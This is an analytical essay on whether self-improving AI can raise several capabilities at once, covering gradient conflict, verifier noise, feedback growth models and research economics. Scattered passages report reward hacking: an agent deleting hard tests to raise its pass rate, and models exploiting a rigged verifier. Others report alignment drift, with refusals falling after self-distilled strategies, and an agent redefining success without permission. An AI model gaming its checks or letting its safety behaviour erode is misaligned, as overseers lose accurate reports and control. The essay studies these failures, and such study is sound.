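# Whether a self-improving AI system can improve several capabilities at once without becoming unstable

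## What it means to improve several capabilities at once

A self-improving AI system changes its own weights, code or training process and keeps the changes for later work. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and the code includes whatever surrounds the network and lets it act. Such a system usually needs several abilities. For example, an AI that writes software also has to plan work that takes days, read documentation and stay within the permissions given by the people who run it. It takes both mathematics and experiments to find out whether a system can improve several abilities together, over many rounds of changing itself, without something else going wrong.

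The statistician Irving John Good described the idea of self-improving machines in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called the result an "intelligence explosion". An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. He added a condition, which Gizmodo reproduces, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

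Good starts from a machine that already excels at everything, so the question of whether abilities rise together doesn't arise. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised it fifty years later in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), which lists "multidimensionality of optimization" among the obstacles to self-improving software, meaning that every change brings gains in some areas and losses in others. If one program is better at chess and another at poker, studying them won't show which is the improvement unless somebody supplies a rule for comparing abilities, such as a weighted sum of scores or a floor below which no score may fall. Yampolskiy suggests an IQ test adapted to machines, but concedes that a system would then have to test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knew how to do.

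Not every change is a trade-off. Yampolskiy also counts a program as improved if it solves the same problems faster, and such a speed-up need not make it worse at chess or poker. But when one score rises and another falls, "improvement" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a rule for judging the overall result.

### A coding agent that edits itself

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and writes patches in a loop. Suppose one can also retrain its weights on examples of its own work, rewrite its tools (such as the scripts it uses to search a codebase), and revise the tests it uses to judge patches. Each of these is a self-modification, a lasting change the system makes to itself. The tools and tests belong to the harness, the code around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and checks.

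Researchers have built parts of this agent but seldom the whole agent. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a "self-edit" broadly, to include new weights, different behaviour at the time of use, or a better harness. Its experiments allow only one kind, in which the model produces training data and settings and a fixed procedure updates the weights. The full range of possible edits is too large to search or evaluate easily.

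Self-modifications also differ in depth. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. A shallow repair is a standing instruction to run the tests first. A deeper repair changes the agent's rule for picking training examples, so that it sees more corrected cases of missed tests. The deepest of the three replaces the procedure for revising such rules, so that the agent searches over several candidate rules instead of adjusting a single rule from a count of failures. The paper reserves the term recursive self-improvement for this last case, where the system revises its way of improving and then uses the revised way in later rounds. A looser usage, common elsewhere, covers any self-modification that makes the system better at making further improvements. This could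 include a good debugging tool if the agent goes on to debug its own code with it.

### Two things called axes

Papers on this subject often use the word "axis", but with different meanings. It can mean a measurable ability of the system, such as coding or long-term planning (a capability axis). It can also mean a component the system can change, such as its weights, architecture, update rule or tools, and "design part" is a clearer name for this. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses "axis" to mean a design part and lists five. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers along two axes of a different kind: what a system improves and how much humans still check.

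A system's abilities don't correspond one-to-one with the parts of its design. If the coding agent retrains its weights on bug fixes, its coding score changes, but its planning and its readiness to refuse a dangerous request may change too, because they all depend on the same weights. A better search script may improve coding without changing the weights at all. The number of parts a system can change therefore doesn't determine how many abilities it has or how many of them are tested.

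A theorem about design parts can therefore leave the question about abilities open. Wang and colleagues study a learner's expected error on data from one fixed source, which is a single number. Suppose half of that data consists of coding tasks and half of planning tasks, and a self-modification cuts the coding error from 40% to 10% but raises the planning error from 20% to 30%. Average error falls from 30% to 20%, so the learner has improved by the theorem's measure even though it has become worse at planning. Conversely, a proof that no change of weights could improve coding and planning together would not rule out gains from a new planning tool that leaves the weights unchanged.

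### Proxy scores, gates and alignment

Developers want to know how well the software written by a new version of the coding agent will serve users over the coming years. They can't measure this when they have to make a decision about the new version, so they use a proxy score, a measurable substitute for the true goal, such as the share of visible tests that a patch passes.

Chen and colleagues include this dependence in their definition, under which a system improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, with "better" defined by some evaluator. They mainly distinguish systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator from systems that also modify the criteria or the machinery of improvement. The coding agent joins the second group when it revises its tests, and it can then raise the pass rate by deleting a hard test instead of fixing the bug. Pu and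 colleagues collect reports of roughly similar cases, in which the score no longer reflected the goal. In one, a model's reviews of code became more favourable while the code got worse. In another, the evaluator changed alongside the skills it evaluated, and once the experimenters removed its fixed reference points, a metric for report-writing passed almost everything.

A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification. In *STABLE* (2025), a language model proposes edits to itself, and the gate checks each edit against set metrics before accepting it, so that new material doesn't wipe out the old. A gate can fail by accepting a harmful change or by rejecting a useful one. A gate that rejects everything avoids the first error but also prevents any progress. Any gate that relies on a proxy score inherits the faults of that score.

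Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals and respects the limits its overseers intend. Pu and colleagues distinguish it from merely raising a proxy score, and they allow for overseers changing their minds. If a company tells the coding agent to stop publishing packages without review, and the agent stops, the change in behaviour doesn't make it less aligned. If the agent decides on its own that deadlines matter more than review, it has redefined success without permission. If alignment is treated as another capability axis and measured by, say, how often the agent refuses harmful requests, that measure is also a proxy score, because an agent that refused every request would score perfectly.

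### Four kinds of instability

"Instability" here can mean any of four failures: runaway or oscillating growth, loss of learnability, loss of one skill as another improves, and alignment drift. They have different causes, and a system can have one without the others.

Runaway growth comes from feedback. Suppose the coding agent needs eight days for its first rewrite, and each rewrite halves the time that the next one takes. The rewrites would take eight days, then four, two, one and so on, and the infinite series would fit into sixteen days. Physical limits would stop the halving long before that. Feedback also need not produce runaway growth. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises other programs for speed and then optimises itself. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. Feedback can also make scores swing. If the agent retrains each week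 only on the previous week's failures, a bad week for planning leads to a week of planning practice, during which its coding gets worse. It then spends the next week practising coding, and the cycle continues.

A learner has the statistical property of learnability when good results on a limited set of examples are a reason to expect good results on new ones. If the coding agent can store a special case for every test it fails, with no limit on how many, it can pass any test suite, including one with random answers. A perfect score is then no guide to how well it will handle the next bug report, even though its visible record never gets worse. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in contemporary coding agents, in which an agent adds templates, a planner, and a verifier, and each edit looks justified by the tests at hand, but the range of programs it could produce may grow faster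 than the evidence can support.

Machine learning researchers have long studied how models lose one skill while learning another, a problem they call catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training material and then retrains on it. The researchers applied a series of these updates and, after each one, retested the model on every task it had already seen. Performance on earlier tasks declined gradually as the updates accumulated. The researchers had not trained SEAL to retain old material and presented the result as a baseline, so it does not show how much safeguards against forgetting would help.

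Alignment drift is a gradual change in a system's goals or safety behaviour over repeated updates. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its own attempts. They then gave the model those strategies and asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused still didn't lead to a successful attack. The experimenters did not change the model's weights, so strategies from ordinary programming work were enough to weaken its safety behaviour. A refusal rate can't show whether the agent's goals had changed or it had only become less cautious, but either would count as drift.

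Runaway growth differs from the other kinds of instability because some developers are trying to bring it about. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) describes a company, valued at $1 billion, that two former Anthropic researchers founded to sell self-improving AI research. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu attributes part of the laboratory's recent gains to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that AI able to build better AI could bring enormous benefits in science and healthcare. In the mathematics of systems that change over time, "unstable" only means that a small push grows instead of dying away, and money earning compound interest is unstable in that sense.

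Nobody has a comparable reason to want the other failures. A developer might knowingly accept worse poker for better chess under a rule that ranks chess higher, but forgetting can weaken poker skill whether or not the rule allows that trade. Oscillation doesn't help anyone either. Even welcome growth makes the remaining failures harder to handle. When each rewrite takes half as long as the last, overseers have half as long to notice that planning has worsened or that refusals have become rare. Anthropic makes the related point that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control, and that securing and monitoring systems would matter much more.

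### What a proof can establish

Much of the debate about these failures rests on theorems. Under stated assumptions, an impossibility result shows that no procedure of a given kind can achieve or guarantee some outcome, while a feasibility result shows that at least one procedure can. A proof that no procedure can guarantee an outcome is often weaker than it sounds, because it may need only one case in which the procedure fails, and an engineer may never meet that case. A feasibility result can also be of limited practical use, because the procedure may require more resources than anyone would commit.

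Yampolskiy's paper contains an argument that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, but the argument relies on too broad a meaning of "can solve". It says that if a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself into one that can, the rewriting was part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. This counts a program as able to solve anything it might manage after any amount of rewriting itself. By the same standard, a newborn can already do calculus, because it could learn to later. If "can solve" instead means "can solve within an hour", there is no contradiction, because the new version can solve within an hour a problem that the old one couldn't.

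Hopeful arguments also depend on an assumption about how abilities change together. Yampolskiy recounts an induction by the philosopher David Chalmers: if each system can build a slightly more capable successor, then enough generations lead to superintelligence. The induction needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next system. A coding agent whose rewrites improved its chess but not its programming would not satisfy this thesis.

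Wang and colleagues prove that, if the data come independently from one unchanging source, a suitable gate will with high probability let through only changes that reduce a learner's true error. The proof doesn't cover a coding agent whose users bring it harder requests after every upgrade, because the source of its data keeps changing. Such an agent may well keep improving, but the proof is no reason to count on it.

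## When one update can raise every score

The simplest case is a single change to a system's weights. Each score has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the score rises as each weight increases. The gradient can be drawn as an arrow in the space of all possible weights, pointing in the direction that raises the score fastest. A small enough step raises the score if it is less than 90 degrees from this arrow, and lowers it if it is more than 90 degrees away. To raise both its coding score and its planning score, a coding agent therefore needs a small step that is less than 90 degrees from both arrows.

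Gordan's theorem, an 1873 result about linear inequalities, gives the condition for such a step to exist. Either some direction makes an acute angle with every gradient, or some weighted average of the gradients (with no negative weights) is zero, but never both. Both can't hold because a direction at an acute angle to every gradient has a positive dot product with each of them, and therefore with every weighted average, so no average can be zero. To show that one must hold, we can consider the weighted average closest to zero. If it isn't zero, it must make an acute angle with every gradient, because otherwise adding a little more weight to a gradient that fails this condition would bring the average closer to zero. Moving in the direction of this average therefore raises every score.

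The theorem is only about slopes, so a zero average rules out raising every score in proportion to the length of a small step, but it doesn't rule out all joint improvement. A score at the bottom of a valley, for example, has a zero gradient, but any small step raises it.

Gradients are linearly independent if no combination of them cancels to zero, even with negative coefficients allowed. This is more than Gordan's condition needs, so independent gradients always leave a common improving direction. A designer can even choose how fast each score rises relative to the others, because the equations for the chosen rates always have a solution. But a system with only two weights can have at most two independent gradients, so with three scores it can get stuck. For example, three gradients of equal length spaced 120 degrees apart average to zero. With a billion weights and ten scores, the ten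 gradients would have to line up in a very special way to cancel, which is the simplest reason for optimism about large neural networks.

If the gradients are linearly independent, some direction raises every score, but possibly very slowly. For two gradients 179 degrees apart, the best shared direction raises each score at less than 1% of the rate that its own gradient would give.

### A worked example

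Suppose the coding and planning gradients both have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. Their sum also has length 1 and lies along the bisector, 60 degrees from each. If the slopes stayed constant, a step of length *s* along the bisector would raise each score by *s*/2. The slopes change as the weights move, but the smoothness constant limits how quickly. If that constant is 1, curvature can reduce each gain by at most *s*²/2. Both scores therefore rise by at least *s*/2 − *s*²/2, which is positive for any step shorter than 1. The best guaranteed gain is 1/8, at a step of 1/2. Steps of length 1 or longer might still raise both scores, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

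In practice a learner estimates its gradients from a limited sample, so its steps are noisy. Suppose each step is *s* times the sum of the unit bisector and a random vector with mean zero and variance 9 (its average squared length). The noise averages out of the slope term but not the curvature term, because squares are never negative, and the average squared length of the sum is now 1 + 9 = 10. Each score rises on average by at least *s*/2 − 5*s*², so the limit on *s* falls from 1 to 0.1. The best guaranteed average gain falls by the same factor, to 1/80, and any particular step may still lower a score.

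If the planning gradient has the same length as the coding gradient but points in the opposite direction, their average is zero. Any direction that raises coding lowers planning at the same rate, and a step at right angles to both changes neither score except through curvature. If one score is exactly the negative of the other, as when one test rewards short replies and another penalises them on the same questions, no step of any length raises both. Cleaner data and smaller steps don't help in that case. If the tests use different questions, adding weights that let the system tell the questions apart might help.

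### Measured conflict between skills

Researchers who measure this in language models usually report the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. They generally call any negative cosine a conflict, but if neither gradient is zero, some small step will raise both scores unless the cosine is exactly −1. The gradients in the worked example have a cosine of −0.5, and both scores can still rise. A negative cosine does mean that a small step along one skill's gradient alone will lower the other skill's score.

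Such conflicts are common. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) found them throughout training when they taught Llama-3.1-8B mathematics and general chat together by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Qwen-2.5-7B models trained on a mixture did worse than specialists, and even a mixture with 90% mathematics produced a model worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. When they trained on one skill after the other, chat ability dropped sharply if mathematics came second. If mathematics came first, the model ended 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained on chat alone, apparently because mathematics training had made its answers less varied, which left less room for exploration.

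Their remedy builds on a technique called gradient surgery, which removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. If the planning gradient in the worked example were ten times as long as the coding gradient, with the angle still at 120 degrees, simply adding the two would make coding worse, at a rate of 1 − 5 = −4. After surgery, coding would improve at a rate of 0.75 and planning at 75. Cai and colleagues applied surgery separately within each module of the network, and gained on average 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen over ordinary mixed training.

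Some researchers doubt that surgery is what produces gains like these. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites large-scale studies in which standard training did as well as the specialised methods once the experimenters had tuned the weight on each task. In the example, shrinking the planning gradient to a tenth of its length restores the original bisector, and both scores rise without any surgery. On either view, the common direction existed, and ordinary training missed it because the weights were wrong.

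The kind of training matters at least as much. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model on mathematics, science, logic and code, one after another. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate supplied answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
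| Before training | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| After fine-tuning in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| After reinforcement learning in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised all four scores, although the gain in code is close to the margin of error. It also raised all four when the researchers trained every weight of this model and of a larger one with 7 billion parameters. This is about as direct a demonstration of joint improvement as exists, but it covers only four stages and relies on outside answer keys. Fine-tuning lowered all four scores, which fits the gradual forgetting in SEAL, whose self-edits also work by fine-tuning.

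Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to how training on each skill changed the weights. Reinforcement learning made changes over a hundred times smaller than fine-tuning did. Its changes for different skills were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.00001, compared with a magnitude of 0.1 or more for fine-tuning. One update can raise every score when the gradients are perpendicular. With four such gradients of length 1, an equal mixture raises each score at half its full rate, as in the worked example.

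Cai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning but found much more conflict than Zhu and colleagues, who compared the total changes from separate training runs on skills that all have checkable answers. Cai and colleagues compared gradients within one shared run, which rewarded mathematics using an answer key and chat using a learned model of human preferences. Rewards that favour different styles of answer probably account for part of the difference. Other pairs of skills can conflict too. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports negative cosines that recurred between several pairs of four capabilities at different stages of training.

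### The generator-verifier-updater model

So far the gradients have come from the true scores, but a self-improving system has to work from its own judgement of its attempts. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) offers a general model of how that can succeed.

The model starts from a "battery", a set of tasks sorted into families such as planning or social interaction, with a scoring rule and a pass mark for each task, a rule for sampling tasks, and a record of resources used. A capability function condenses the agent's results into one number. All possible batteries make up the space of capabilities, and those that draw on a single family form a "fiber" of that space. The self-improvement coefficient κ is the rate at which the agent's number rises per unit of computing power it uses to change itself. If two billion tokens of practice raise the number from 0.40 to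 0.46, κ averages 0.03 per billion tokens.

In each round, the generator produces attempts, the verifier scores them and gives the better ones more weight, and the updater retrains the agent on the weighted attempts. For a coding agent, these three stages could be writing patches, running tests, and fine-tuning on the patches that pass. If the verifier gives every attempt the same score, the agent doesn't improve on average, because the scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

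Chojecki splits the resulting update into four parts: the true gradient multiplied by a coefficient ρ, noise from generation, noise from verification, and a systematic bias. Here ρ measures how well the update agrees with the true gradient. If the bias is negligible and the noise is uncorrelated with the gradient, the expected score rises whenever

ρ*G*² > (η*L*/2)(ρ*²G*² + σ_G² + σ_V²),

where *G* is the length of the true gradient, η is the step size, *L* is the smoothness constant, and the last two terms are the variances of generation and verification noise. The left side is the gain from slope and the right side is the most that curvature can cost. For the sum of the coding and planning scores in the worked example, *G* is 1, ρ is 1, *L* is 2 and the noise adds up to 9. The inequality then allows any η below 0.1, the same limit as before.

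The condition is sufficient but not necessary. As long as ρ is positive, a small enough step satisfies it, however much noise there is. This weakens what Chojecki calls the "Hallucination Barrier", the claim that a model checking its own work seldom improves because its judgements are as noisy as its attempts. Such noise slows improvement but doesn't make it impossible. The more serious danger with self-checking is that the verifier shares the generator's blind spots, a bias the inequality doesn't account for.

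Averaging several judges reduces verification noise if their errors are independent. Suppose all the noise in the worked example came from one judge. Averaging nine independent judges would cut the noise variance from 9 to 1 and raise the step limit from 0.1 to 0.5. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which nine frontier models were worth about two independent votes. Two independent judges would raise the limit only to about 0.18.

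Chojecki defines "ignition" as the point at which an agent turns computing power into capability without human help, and requires κ to stay positive across the fibers. Steady gains in competition mathematics aren't enough if the agent gets no better at planning, social tasks, acting in an environment or criticising its own work. But the inequality covers only one number at a time, and a combined score can rise while one ability falls. For ignition, the same sequence of updates would have to satisfy the condition for every family separately. By Gordan's theorem, no update can raise every family's score to first order when some weighted average of the families' gradients is zero. Chojecki doesn't show when this conflict is absent, so the paper defines ignition without establishing that an agent can reach it.

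### From one step to many

Whether one update can raise every score depends on the current weights, so a system can run out of such updates even with perfect information. Suppose coding performance peaks at one setting of the weights and planning at another, and each score falls smoothly with distance from its peak. Far from both peaks, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, and the system can raise both scores for a long time. Once it reaches the straight line between the peaks, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Both scores are much higher than at the start, but neither can rise further without the other falling.

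The update may also come to agree less with the true gradient. In Chojecki's rough model, ρ falls in proportion to how far the weights move, because the system learns to exploit its verifier. If ρ starts at 0.8 and loses 0.1 per unit of distance, a rate that is assumed rather than measured, it reaches zero after eight units, whether the system takes eight large steps or eight thousand small ones. Small steps deal with noise but don't prevent this decline, so Chojecki proposes continually renewing the verifier with human data or stronger teachers.

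Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that one training loop can stabilise itself without an outside verifier. In each round, the model draws *n* prompts and writes two answers to each. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. Retraining moves probability towards the answers with higher rewards, while a penalty keeps the new model close to the old one. The main theorem covers a finite set of candidate models, and another version covers linear softmax models, which turn a weighted sum of fixed features into a probability for each answer. Neither covers transformers, the networks behind current language models.

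The proof makes three assumptions. The ideal result of each update belongs to the set of candidate models, the model's favourite answer to any prompt never has a probability below some constant *c* in any round, and the favourite always leads the runner-up by at least a margin γ. Then, with a weak enough penalty and up to logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

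(1/(γδ√*n*)) × (1/√*c* + √*K*/(1 + √(*nc*))^((*T*−1)/2)).

*T* is the number of rounds. *K* measures how unsure the model was at the start, calculated as the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer. The term with *K* shrinks exponentially with *T*, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start.

That conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. The constant *c* also applies to the initial model, so *K* can't be larger than 1/*c*. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the fixed term, and even unlimited rounds can at most halve the bound. For example, if the least certain favourite has a probability of 1%, the fixed term is 10 and the shrinking term starts at 10 or less. Much of the stability result depends on the assumption that confidence never collapses.

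Success in this theorem also means that the model becomes confident, whether or not its answer is right. A model that gives 60% to a wrong answer and 30% to the right one can succeed by raising the wrong one to 99%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in a related method that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. If every round of training reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. With a factor of 2.7, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%, even if it is wrong.

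They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters in this way on a large set of mathematics problems. At first it kept up with a model trained on the true answers. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a related confidence reward, the model's top answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, the model only became more confident. But training on small sets avoided the collapse, and even runs on problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers led the model to correct its answers to two problems outside the training set. The method seems to help where the model's confidence is already a good guide to correctness.

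### A noisy verifier and a biased one

An outside verifier can make mistakes too, and over many steps the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer and errs at random. Let *J* be the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A verifier that passes 70% of correct programs and 40% of broken ones has a *J* of 0.3. In their model of reinforcement learning, the probability *p* of a wrong answer changes at the rate

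−η(*J*/σ)*p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where σ is the spread of the rewards. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise affects only how long this takes. If *J* is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Training on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards showed the switch where the formula puts it. The formula also shows that a model which never produces a correct answer stays stuck, because there is nothing to reinforce.

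The analysis assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the experimenters rigged a verifier for arithmetic problems to accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier was not rigged. *J* could still have been high before training. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word and the verifier is otherwise perfect, *J* is 0.99. Once every answer contains it, the verifier accepts everything and *J* is zero.

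Models don't learn to exploit every flaw. When another rigged rule in the same study worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an experiment with predictions fixed in advance, used software tests that let some wrong programs through but still separated good code from bad on average. Training didn't amplify the errors, although nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that inspection beforehand could have identified.

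A bias can do harm even when the system does not try to exploit it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that estimates the coefficients of a linear equation. In each round, the system generates data from its current estimate, a verifier keeps the data that fit its own set of coefficients, and the system re-estimates from what is left. Early rounds can help because filtering removes noise. But every round also shrinks the gap between the estimate and the verifier's coefficients by at least a fixed proportion. If the amount of data grows without limit, the estimate converges to the verifier's coefficients rather than the true ones, and a stricter verifier only speeds this up.

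A small image generator showed similar patterns. It started with 500 handwritten digits and retrained on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, its error on a standard measure of image quality fell to 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or got worse.

The linear model treats perpendicular directions separately, so two of them can represent two abilities. Suppose the coding estimate starts 3 units from the truth and the planning estimate 0.5 units, and the verifier is correct on coding but off by 1 unit on planning. In the long run, the coding error falls to 0 while the planning error doubles to 1. The total squared error still drops from 9.25 to 1. More data or more rounds won't reduce the planning error, because the system's estimate already matches the verifier's.

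## Growth models in which capabilities feed one another

Abilities can become unstable over many rounds of updates because each one affects how fast the others grow. This can happen even when the gradients line up so that a single update could raise every score. If the coding agent gets better at coding, it can build itself better planning tools, and better planning lets it finish longer coding projects.

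A model with two numbers is enough to show the problem. Suppose that both abilities normally follow a steady course, and let *c* and *p* measure how far coding and planning are above it. In each round, 80% of any extra ability carries over, and each ability also gains 30% of the extra in the other:

*c*(next) = 0.8*c* + 0.3*p*

*p*(next) = 0.3*c* + 0.8*p*

Without the cross-effects, an extra unit of coding ability would shrink to 0.8, then 0.64, and eventually fade away. With them, an extra unit of each ability grows to 1.1, then 1.21, and nearly doubles in seven rounds. The factor 1.1 is an eigenvalue, a number by which the model multiplies a particular mix of the abilities each round. The other eigenvalue, 0.5, applies to the gap between the abilities, which halves each round. Departures from the steady course die away only if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Because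 1.1 is above that limit, growth is runaway, and a shared loss also compounds at 10% a round.

Testing each ability separately wouldn't reveal this, and a short trial might not either. If only coding starts one unit ahead, the extra falls to about 0.73 over the first three rounds, then begins to rise, and doesn't pass 1 again until the eighth.

Stability depends on closed loops rather than on the number of links. If planning helps coding but coding doesn't help planning, both eigenvalues stay at 0.8, however strong that help is. If each helps the other, growth runs away once the product of the two cross-effects exceeds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Two effects of 0.3 are enough, because their product is 0.09.

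Cross-effects can also pull in opposite directions. Suppose each extra unit of planning ability adds 0.7 units to coding in the next round, while each extra unit of coding ability subtracts 0.7 units from planning, perhaps because practice on short patches crowds out practice on long projects. After one round, an extra unit of coding has become 0.8, and planning is at −0.7. After two rounds, coding is at 0.15 and planning at −1.12, and in the third round both are below their normal course. The eigenvalues are the complex numbers 0.8 ± 0.7*i*, so gains and losses alternate. Their magnitude is √(0.8² + 0.7²), or about 1.06, so the oscillations grow. A full cycle takes about nine rounds, and the swings are about 70% larger in each cycle than in the one before.

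### Feedback loops in AI research

Economists have used the same mathematics to study AI research as a whole. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw the research process as a directed graph, with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it helps produce. Every arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, so one very low elasticity makes the whole loop weak.

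Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Efficiency affects the rate of new discoveries directly, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. It also has an indirect effect, since higher efficiency produces more capable models, which then help with the research. The total elasticity *E* of discoveries with respect to efficiency is

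*E* = direct effect + (efficiency → capabilities) × (capabilities → discoveries).

The growth rate is the rate of discovery divided by the current level of efficiency. When efficiency rises by 1%, discoveries rise by *E*%, so the growth rate changes by about *E* − 1 per cent. If *E* is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If *E* is below 1, efficiency still grows, but at a falling percentage rate. For example, a direct effect of 0.5 and a loop of 2 × 0.2 give an *E* of 0.9, and strengthening the last arrow in the loop from 0.2 to 0.3 raises *E* to 1.1.

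An appendix treats efficiency in training models and efficiency in running them as separate quantities that help each other. Progress then accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities exceeds 1. With direct effects of 0.8 and cross-effects of 0.3, that eigenvalue is 1.1, so two lines of research that would each slow down alone would speed up together. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the link is currently this strong. They cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but stalled after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour produced gains for longer.

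Acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if that stage becomes free, the total cost only halves. Gains also run out when a part has little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. An agent that can change its harness but not its weights may also reach such a limit. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting bursts of progress "growth spurts", and expect them because AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others.

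### Narrow and broad capabilities

Most of these models use a single number for capability, but Cunningham and colleagues also split it into narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so the condition for accelerating efficiency doesn't depend on broad ones. An AI could become better and better at speeding up its own training without improving much at running a business or caring for patients.

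Broad capabilities accelerate only if enough of the progress in efficiency carries over to them. Suppose *E* is 1.2, so that each 1% rise in efficiency raises efficiency's growth rate by 0.2%. If the same 1% rise also weakens the link from efficiency to broad capabilities by 0.5%, the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 0.3%. This could happen if algorithms were easy to test automatically but good data on other kinds of work remained scarce.

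Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with gains concentrated in software, games, mathematics and other areas where a computer can check the answer. They also describe how it might spread, for instance if a narrow system found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. They acknowledge that the division between narrow and broad is crude. Coding is useful for both AI research and the economy, and "broad" covers many abilities that could rise and fall separately.

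### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI research is already accelerating on its own. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that after each tripling of efficiency, keeping the same pace takes three times as much effort. Each tripling of efficiency also adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if seven extra points can triple research effort without any new people or computers, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

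The observed figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, a gain of seven points less than doubles research effort.

Even 9% is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI is very unlikely to help as much as making employees work four times as fast at everything. Code output per engineer rose eightfold, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human labour is also only one input to research, so a faster engineer still has to wait for experiments to run.

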